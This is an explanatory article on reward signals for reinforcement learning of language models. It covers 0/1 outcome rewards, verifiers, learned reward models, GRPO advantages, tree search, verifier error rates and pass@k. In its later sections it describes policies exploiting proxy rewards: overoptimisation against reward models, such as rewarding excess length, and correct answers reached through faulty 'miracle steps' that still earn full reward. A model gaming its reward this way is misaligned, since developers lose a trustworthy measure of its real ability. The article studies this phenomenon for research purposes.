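# Outcome rewards, learned reward models and verifiers as training signals for search-guided reinforcement learning

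## What are the three signals, and where does search use them?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text. They first used it mainly to make replies more helpful, and since late 2024 they have also used it on a large scale to improve mathematics, programming and other work with many steps. The language model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Each complete response it produces during training is a *rollout*.

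The source of the number depends on the task. When quality is a matter of judgement, it is usually a *learned reward model*, a network trained on human or AI judgements, mostly choices between pairs of responses, to give a response a graded score. When correctness can be checked, the source can be a *verifier*, a procedure that decides whether a response is correct. A verifier may be a program that compares answers, a test suite, a proof checker or another language model. An *outcome reward* is a score for the finished response alone, often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier supplies the reward.

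*Search* means generating many attempts, or many continuations of a partial attempt, and using scores to decide which to pursue. In *search-guided reinforcement learning*, the policy then learns from what the search found, so scoring errors can misdirect both exploration and learning.

### Three overlapping names

A signal has a target (the finished answer or the separate steps), a source (a program, a proof checker, a network that learned from preferences, a language model with a prompt) and a form (0/1 or graded). "Outcome reward" fixes the target and "learned reward model" fixes the source. "Verifier" describes a job, deciding correctness, which either a program or a network can do. One signal therefore often goes by two of the names. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) even defines the outcome reward through a verifier:

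$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the bold 1 equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise.

| Signal | Target | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Final answer | Program with an answer key | 0/1 |
| Unit tests | Finished program | Program that runs the code | 0/1, or share of tests passed |
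| Proof checking | Finished formal proof | Proof checker such as Lean | 0/1 |
| Model-based verifier | Final answer, usually beside a reference | Language model | Usually 0/1 |
| Preference reward model | Whole response | Network that learned from pairwise choices | Graded |
| Outcome reward model | Finished solution | Network that learned from correct/incorrect labels | Graded (a probability) |
| Process reward model | Each step | Network that learned from step labels | Graded |

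In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert illustrates the range of signals with a few prompts. A request to explain opportunity cost has no answer key, so scoring the reply requires judging its clarity and completeness. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a program extracts the number from the response's answer box and compares it with 77. If it asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a verifier runs the code on known cases and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes. Some set-ups instead give a reward proportional to the number of tests passed, which produces a graded score without a learned model.

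A preference model's graded scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The standard version uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, so adding five to every score would change no prediction. A response that scores 2.3 is rated better than one that scores 1.9, but we can't tell from the scores whether either is correct.

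Real systems mix these properties. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method now most common in RLVR, scored finished solutions with a network trained on labels from a rule that checked the answers.

### How "verifier" changed its meaning

The word "verifier" can mislead readers of older papers, where it may mean a learned network with a graded output. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used models of 6 and 175 billion parameters. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the probability that a solution was correct. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest.

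Others soon called the network of Cobbe and colleagues an "outcome-supervised reward model". The term appeared in 2022, according to Lambert in *Reward Modeling*, and *V-STaR* (2024) applies it to their network. *Tulu 3* (2024), which coined "RLVR", then replaced the reward model with a deterministic function that gives a constant reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" fitted better because a program can pass its tests without being the only correct program.

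Papers on training now mostly use "verifier" in the newer sense. *VeriGate* (2026), for instance, contrasts process reward models with "ground-truth verifiers". The older sense persists in work on test-time search, where *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls outcome and process reward models the two canonical designs of verifier.

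Learned models are also being called verifiers again. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) divides model-based verifiers into language models trained specifically to compare an answer with a reference answer and general models that are only prompted to do so. Both kinds receive the reference answer, whereas Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 model received only the problem and the solution, which makes it a learned reward model in current terms.

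### The training loop

One round of RLVR has four steps, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out as follows.

1. Sample. The policy writes a group of G independent responses to the same prompt.
2. Score. A verifier or a reward model gives each response a reward.
3. Compute advantages. The algorithm compares each reward with the rewards of the rest of the group. An advantage is the amount by which a response did better or worse than expected.
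4. Update. The algorithm raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

The last step rests on the policy-gradient identity behind REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The left side is the direction to move the parameters θ to increase the expected reward fastest. We can estimate the right side from samples. For each response y, the gradient of its log-probability points towards parameters that make y more likely. The sign of R − b determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. The baseline b is any number that does not depend on y. Subtracting it leaves the average direction unchanged and can reduce the noise in the estimate. With a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is the probability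 of success (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*), so following the gradient raises the policy's success rate.

*DeepSeekMath*'s method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, takes the baseline from the group and then rescales:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem and the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, even in the good steps of a failed attempt. If all eight solutions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect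 on the update.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. A single success among eight responses, for example, gets an advantage of 2.65. Such prompts do not necessarily dominate training, however. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with 0/1 rewards the update from one prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the contrast between the average correct and the average incorrect response. That multiplier is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four. Without the division, the multipliers would be 0.11 and 0.25. The division therefore narrows the gap between lopsided and evenly split groups, but lopsided groups still get less weight.

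The same formula works with graded scores, which can give two wrong solutions different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process reward models, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. To limit how much the policy changes, most implementations clip the size of each update and penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually its own starting point.

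### Four kinds of search

In *best-of-N*, the simplest search method, the policy writes N complete responses, the signal scores them, and the search keeps the one with the highest score. A weighted variant in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) adds up the scores of all responses that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

*Beam search* scores partial solutions, so it needs a signal that can score individual steps. For example, with sixteen beams and a width of four, the policy writes sixteen candidate first steps, a process reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best four. The policy then writes four continuations of each, making sixteen new candidates, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search refines this method by having the policy continue each candidate for a few more steps before the reward model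 scores it, which requires generating those extra steps.

*Monte Carlo tree search* keeps a record of what it has tried as a tree of partial solutions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe its four phases. Selection walks down the tree to a promising node, expansion adds new steps from the language model, simulation plays on from there to estimate the eventual reward, and backpropagation passes that estimate back up the path. At each node s, selection takes the action a with the highest value of

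$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Q is the current estimate of the reward to come, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search took action a there. The second term, weighted by the constant c, is larger for actions the search has tried less often. A branch with a poor early score can therefore get another visit, whereas beam search would have dropped it permanently.

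*Expert iteration* uses search to train a policy. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as an expert that finds better decisions than the policy would make alone. The policy, as the apprentice, trains to reproduce those decisions and then guides the next search. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) applied this to language models that write formal proofs, and found that search interleaved with learning far outperformed search alone at the same compute budget. A later prover, BFS-Prover-V2, works at a much larger scale. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) reports that the prover runs about ten million tree searches per round and then trains on the steps of the successful proofs.

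### Selecting and weighting

A score can decide which attempts survive during search. It can also set the weight of each attempt in the policy update during training, and in GRPO also the sign. Wei and colleagues call the first effect transient and the second durable, because search guidance disappears once the task is over, while a parameter update carries over to later prompts. A wrong score in best-of-N therefore spoils one answer, while the same score in training makes answers of that kind more likely in the future.

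In expert iteration, search affects training because the policy never trains on anything the search discards. Search and training can still use different signals. For example, a process reward model may choose among branches, while an answer checker decides which finished solutions the policy will imitate.

A score can also influence training indirectly. In the AlphaZero family of game-playing programs, the policy learns from the visit counts of the tree search. Molfetta and colleagues use 50 simulations per position. If three legal moves received 30, 15 and 5 of these, the policy would train towards probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (at the default temperature of 1). A bias in the value estimates would shift visits towards the wrong move and so bias the training target.

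Plain GRPO has no separate search stage, although Lambert describes repeated sampling as a light search over behaviour. GRPO trains on all eight rollouts and gives the failed ones negative weight.

### Errors

The standard for judging a signal is the *true reward*, the score the designer intends. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish it from the reward the verifier emits and note that defining the true reward already involves a choice. For example, giving a 1 to a correct answer reached through muddled reasoning is an error only if the reasoning matters as well as the answer. Cobbe and colleagues called such solutions false positives, though their labels counted them as correct.

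A *false positive* is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct response that it rejects. Consider a made-up verifier and 1,000 rollouts, of which 200 are correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Incorrect | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The true positive rate is 180/200 = 0.90, so the false negative rate is 0.10. The false positive rate is 40/800 = 0.05. *Youden's index* J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.85. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts incorrect responses more often. If the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, a correct response earns 0.90 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.05. The policy learns from the difference between them, J, which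 stays the same when the group baseline is subtracted from both.

J doesn't measure the share of accepted responses that are wrong, because that share also depends on the policy. In the table it is 40 of 220, or 18%. On harder prompts, the policy might get only 20 of 1,000 responses right. The same verifier would then accept 18 correct and 49 incorrect responses. Its J would still be 0.85, but 73% of the responses it accepted would be wrong. This share matters more than J when search trains the policy to imitate every accepted response.

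If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the six incorrect solutions in the earlier group of eight, three solutions pass instead of two. That incorrect solution's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1.29, and the advantage of each correct solution falls from 1.73 to 1.29. If the verifier instead wrongly rejects one of the two correct solutions, that solution's advantage falls to −0.38, and training makes the policy less likely to produce it.

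These definitions require a pass-or-fail verdict, but a learned reward model outputs a score, which gives a verdict only once someone sets a threshold. Its errors are more naturally described as misrankings, where it scores a worse response above a better one. Best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring response, so a misranking matters only if it changes which response comes first.

### Two kinds of coverage

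A signal's *task coverage* is the range of tasks and responses it can score, and its error rates describe only responses within that range. Coverage can be narrow, as in *Tulu 3*, whose training set of 29,946 prompts comes from two mathematics collections and a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check. *StructVRM* (2025) sorts its problems by how they can be scored, using exact matching for multiple-choice and similar questions and a model-based verifier for answers with several parts or many equivalent forms.

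There is no sharp line between the answers a verifier can check and those it can't. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference answer is a set of four number pairs. A response that put each pair in its own answer box failed the strictest matching script, but two more tolerant programs and OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, accepted it. Tolerance also has a drawback, since o3 gave credit for a partially correct set.

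*Policy coverage* is a property of the model, the probability that the policy already gives to correct solutions. Rad and colleagues show that when coverage is exactly zero, the policy can't learn even from a perfect verifier, because it never produces a correct rollout for the update to reinforce. Low coverage is nearly as bad. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one success in only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts. Training can also reduce coverage. Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning their solution-writing model after two passes through the data because, with further passes, the 6-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems at least once in 100 tries. Search can help increase coverage. BFS-Prover-V2's tree search finds proofs that its language model would hardly ever write in one attempt, and the next round of training uses them as successful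 examples.

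## What can a 0/1 outcome reward teach?

A 0/1 outcome reward gives the policy at most one bit of feedback on a response that may be thousands of tokens long. It usually gives less, because a predictable result carries little information. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, one reward carries at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. H is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. In the second case a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014, but 99 of every 100 attempts fail. On hard problems, most of the computing effort therefore goes into waiting for a rare success.

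### Groups with identical rewards

A group's rewards affect the GRPO update only if the group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure. For G independent rollouts, the probability of a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Success probability p | Bits per reward, at most | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.47 | 57% | 14 |
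| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

Eight failed attempts at a problem suggest that it is hard, but GRPO doesn't use that information. As a result, the problems that most require new methods are also the most likely to produce no update, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

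One remedy is to filter out uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This stabilises the size of the updates, but the discarded rollouts still take compute to generate, and the filter removes the hardest problems most often. Larger groups don't avoid this wasted compute. At p = 0.01, 27% of groups of 32 are mixed, which gives slightly fewer mixed groups per rollout than groups of eight.

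Another remedy is a curriculum, which selects problems of suitable difficulty for the current policy. Cai and colleagues first sample each problem up to 256 times with each of three random seeds and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the policy's ability. The policy learns to imitate these solutions, then trains with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. They repeat this procedure three times because the sorting goes out of date as the policy improves. Each round requires up to 768 attempts per problem, plus the stronger model. A curriculum can also be too selective. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on hard problems and found that it gradually forgot easy ones.

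### Partial credit

Partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, distinguishes between failed attempts, so a group of eight failures can still produce an update. Ten tests allow eleven possible scores, so one reward can carry up to 3.5 bits. But some of that information may reflect a superficial resemblance to the right answer, and the policy will learn from it too.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 0.8-billion-parameter model with a Wikipedia search tool, on questions that require linking two to four facts. The exact-match reward was 1 if the answer matched a reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise. The token-F1 reward gave partial credit for shared words, calculated as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so "Michelle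 Obama" would score 0.5 against the reference "Barack Obama". A third reward was token-F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any well-formed response.

They then measured exact-match accuracy on seven sets of questions, six of which played no part in training. The untrained model scored 0.092. These are the best scores within the first 180 training steps:

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
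|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Token-F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Token-F1 with minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though exact match was also the test metric. Uniform groups are a plausible explanation. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts were exact matches, so at most 22% of groups of five could be mixed. Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how many groups were uniform, but the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients. Much of the deficit came from rollouts that never produced an answer. On questions that required several facts, 23% of rollouts gave no answer after exact-match training, against 13% and 5% for the other two rewards. Exact match gives a wrong answer the same zero as no answer, so it offers less incentive to finish.

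The evidence is weak, since it comes from one model, one training set and three seeds. If the rewards were equally good, exact match would still come last on all three seeds with probability 1/27, and some reward would do so with probability 1/9. The experimenters also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they reported its score. Exact match may just be slower to start, since one of its runs rose from 0.249 to 0.318 when training continued to step 310.

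Partial credit had a drawback even in this experiment. The reward with a minimum gave credit for well-formed wrong answers, so it reached the highest training scores of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training. Results from larger models conflict. Jayadas and colleagues cite one experiment at 7 billion parameters in which token-F1 also did better, and another at 3 billion and above in which it did worse because the policy stopped giving answers.

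### Credit within a response

Because all the tokens in a response share one advantage, an outcome reward also reinforces the mistaken steps of a successful rollout. With enough data, some of this misplaced credit averages out. Suppose a bad habit appears in half of all rollouts and lowers the success rate from 30% to 20%. Rollouts with the habit then receive a lower average reward, so training discourages it. But the signal is weak, and the gap between the two success rates reaches twice its standard error only after about 300 rollouts.

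To see how often outcome rewards misassign credit, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model judge each step in 1,000 solutions by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have been rewarded, while in solutions with an incorrect answer, 49.9% of the steps were right but would have been penalized. These rates depend on the judge, which probably missed some errors, since it found no wrong step in 18 of the solutions with incorrect answers. Rewarding steps individually addresses the misassigned credit if the steps can be scored reliably.

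An outcome reward doesn't train the policy to remove a flaw that leaves the final answer unchanged, no matter how many rollouts the reward is averaged over.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied these flaws in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with outcome rewards. Four annotators examined correct answers to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted 131 flaws into six types. The most common type, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. In 21 cases the model made a "miracle step", a jump from confused or invalid work to a correct expression.

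Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning greatly inflate measured ability. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American math competition with whole-number answers, the model reached a correct answer through sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts on only 26.7% of problems. Counting final answers alone raised that figure by 31.2 percentage points.

Memorization probably explains part of the gap. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. A model that has partly memorized an answer can write a failed derivation, jump to the answer and still receive the full reward.

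Larger models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. The same team picked 32 questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had come from faulty reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers came from faulty reasoning, as did 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems, because these questions were chosen to be troublesome. All of these models date from 2025.

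None of this shows that outcome rewards create bad reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked solutions from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models by hand and found the same kinds of error, more often on harder problems. Choosing the best of 256 solutions with a reward model didn't eliminate these errors. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares results before and after outcome training. On problems with images, training raised the share of correct answers but left unchanged the share that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning, so the extra correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

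### Does training extend what a model can solve?

Since the update can reinforce only what the policy samples, training may make the policy more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve without enabling it to solve any others. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem it is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

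At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it mostly measures policy coverage. A problem with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but at 0.01% the chance is 2.5%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared open models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after outcome-reward training on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each (k = 1), but their starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In the team's own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The team concluded that training had concentrated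 probability on solutions that the base model could already produce.

A model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right answer by accident, so Yue and colleagues checked derivations by hand on grade-school problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the trained model's solutions were quite probable under the base model, though they tested this on only two problems. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

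Such a result is likely given how the update works, but it isn't inevitable, because all prompts share the same parameters. Suppose a solution requires ten steps and the policy gets each one right 30% of the time, so that it succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 80%, it will succeed about once in nine. Whether we call that a new ability or a more probable old one depends on how many attempts we allow the base model.

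*Select and Improve* (2026) tests this kind of transfer with chains of algebra problems in which each part uses the previous result. Reinforcement learning produced large gains on chains of three to five parts when the initial fine-tuning included chains of two, but no gain when it included only the separate skills. The policy could extend a way of combining skills to longer chains once it had seen short ones, but it didn't discover how to combine them by itself.

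Others question the measurements. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, notes that estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same rollouts, so two curves can appear to cross by chance. Yang re-tested nine public models at their usual token limits and found a statistically supported crossover in only one, which lost significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Token limits also distort the comparison. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model failed to finish 31% of its responses and its trained version 12%, and every unfinished response counted as wrong.

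On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, starting at somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts per problem. One of them was ProRL, whose developers had argued that long training on varied tasks extends a model's abilities. The results did not support a similar loss for two models with 7 billion parameters.

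For each of the two smaller models, the loss came from 33 problems, about 3% of the total, that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. The crossover disappeared when these problems were excluded. The trained models had settled on wrong answers to these problems, and a single wrong answer accounted for more than half of the responses. Training can therefore have opposite effects on problems that start out equally hard. The base model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, but after training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

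Yang also ran a controlled test, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and sampling up to 4,096 attempts on each of 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, which is within the margin of error. Only the version with groups of eight had a statistically supported crossover, and it had gained 23 points on a single attempt. A model trained to imitate reference solutions gained about half as much on a single attempt but stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. For small models, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues described is real but far smaller than the gain in reliability.

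The difficulty of the training problems also matters. Nguyen and colleagues sorted competition problems by difficulty and trained separate copies of their 3-billion-parameter model on easy and hard ones for 512 steps. Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 on all three test sets, by 1.8 to 4.7 points, while training on hard problems changed it by +1.1, +0.2 and −0.9 points. When training on the hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but the model kept solving more of the problems that the base model had failed to solve. An average over easy and hard problems can hide these gains, because forgetting dominates the average on material the base model knows well, even though there is little to forget on unfamiliar material.

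Other reports from November 2026 are closer to the original claim. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the improvement in arithmetic to changes in the model's output distribution and reports that its internal representations of reasoning errors stayed largely the same. Some models improve even with random rewards, which also suggests that training can bring out abilities they already have.

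The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes larger-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which average performance and best-of-K performance rose together throughout training. The developer, Cursor, measured this partly on its own benchmark, so the result is hard to compare with the academic ones. It is still evidence against a general trade-off between average and best-of-K performance.

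Coverage can also grow if something supplies the successes that the policy can't find alone. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the curriculum of Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5. Some of that gain must come from the teacher's solutions, which brought in methods from outside the policy. But the teacher wrote only a small number of them, and the rest of the gain came from the 0/1 reward once the policy had begun to succeed.

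## What does a learned reward model add, and when does optimising it stop helping?

Unlike a 0/1 reward, a learned reward model can give two failed attempts different scores, and it can score an essay as easily as an arithmetic answer. But its scores are predictions of someone's judgement, and with enough optimisation the policy moves towards responses whose scores are too high.

### From choices to scores

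To turn a judge's choices between pairs of responses into scores, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a positive strength p, and that the judge chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

A network's output can be any number, so we write each strength as $p=e^{r}$, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

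where σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over pairs, and maximising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors. For one pair, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

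A learned reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. Lambert notes that developers normally train it for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

The earlier scores of 2.3 and 1.9 differ by 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the judge prefers the first response. The loss is 0.51 if the judge prefers the first response and 0.91 if the judge prefers the second. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap is the probability the model assigned to the choice the judge didn't make, so an unexpected choice produces a larger update (0.60) than an expected one (0.40).

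The gap between two responses' scores represents the log-odds that a judge prefers one to the other, not how much better it is. If 99 judges in 100 prefer A because B contains a typo, the ideal gap is 4.6, and it is the same if they prefer A because B recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Scores also aren't comparable across prompts. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave every loss unchanged. This doesn't affect best-of-N or GRPO, which compare responses only within a prompt.

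### What a graded score can reach

A learned reward model can score responses to open-ended requests, which a program may be unable to check. Where programs can check responses, a learned model can still accept more of the correct ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* compares the two on 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems with awkward answer formats. When scores of at least 1 counted as acceptance, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 91.7% of the correct responses, while three answer-matching programs accepted between 10.1% and 68.4%.

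The learned model also accepted 46.4% of the incorrect responses. Raising the threshold to 7 reduced that to 18.1%, but then only 62.4% of the correct responses passed. At the best of the four thresholds, its Youden's index was 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the best program, which accepted no incorrect responses. The learned model covered more but was worse at separating correct from incorrect responses. These errors were measured before any policy had trained against it.

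### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring the effect of optimising against a reward model requires the true reward for many responses, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm, and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

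The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

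Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N. The derivative α − 2βd is zero at d = α/2β = 2, so the peak lies at a KL divergence of 4 nats. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Setting this to 4 gives N ≈ 147. The rest of the curve is:

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
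| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten samples already give 83% of the best possible gain, and after the peak the gain falls slowly as compute increases. A proxy with half the β would peak at N = 24 million, so in practice the budget would run out long before more search reduced the gain.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, the peak is at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.08. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-N has lost its entire gain at twice its peak distance, while reinforcement learning retains 61% of its peak gain.

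Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than search to achieve the same improvement. Equal KL divergence therefore doesn't mean equal optimisation, and comparing the methods on that basis doesn't show that training is safer than search. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

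The true reward falls, rather than levelling off, only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Selecting for high scores always selects partly for errors that happen to raise the score, but if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, the true reward keeps rising at half the speed of the proxy. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of an error that grows. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are far too long.

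Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they overoptimised less. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

All of these models belonged to the GPT-3 family and used one distribution of instructions. The design also excludes any gap between the labels and what people want, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

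### How much does more preference data buy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

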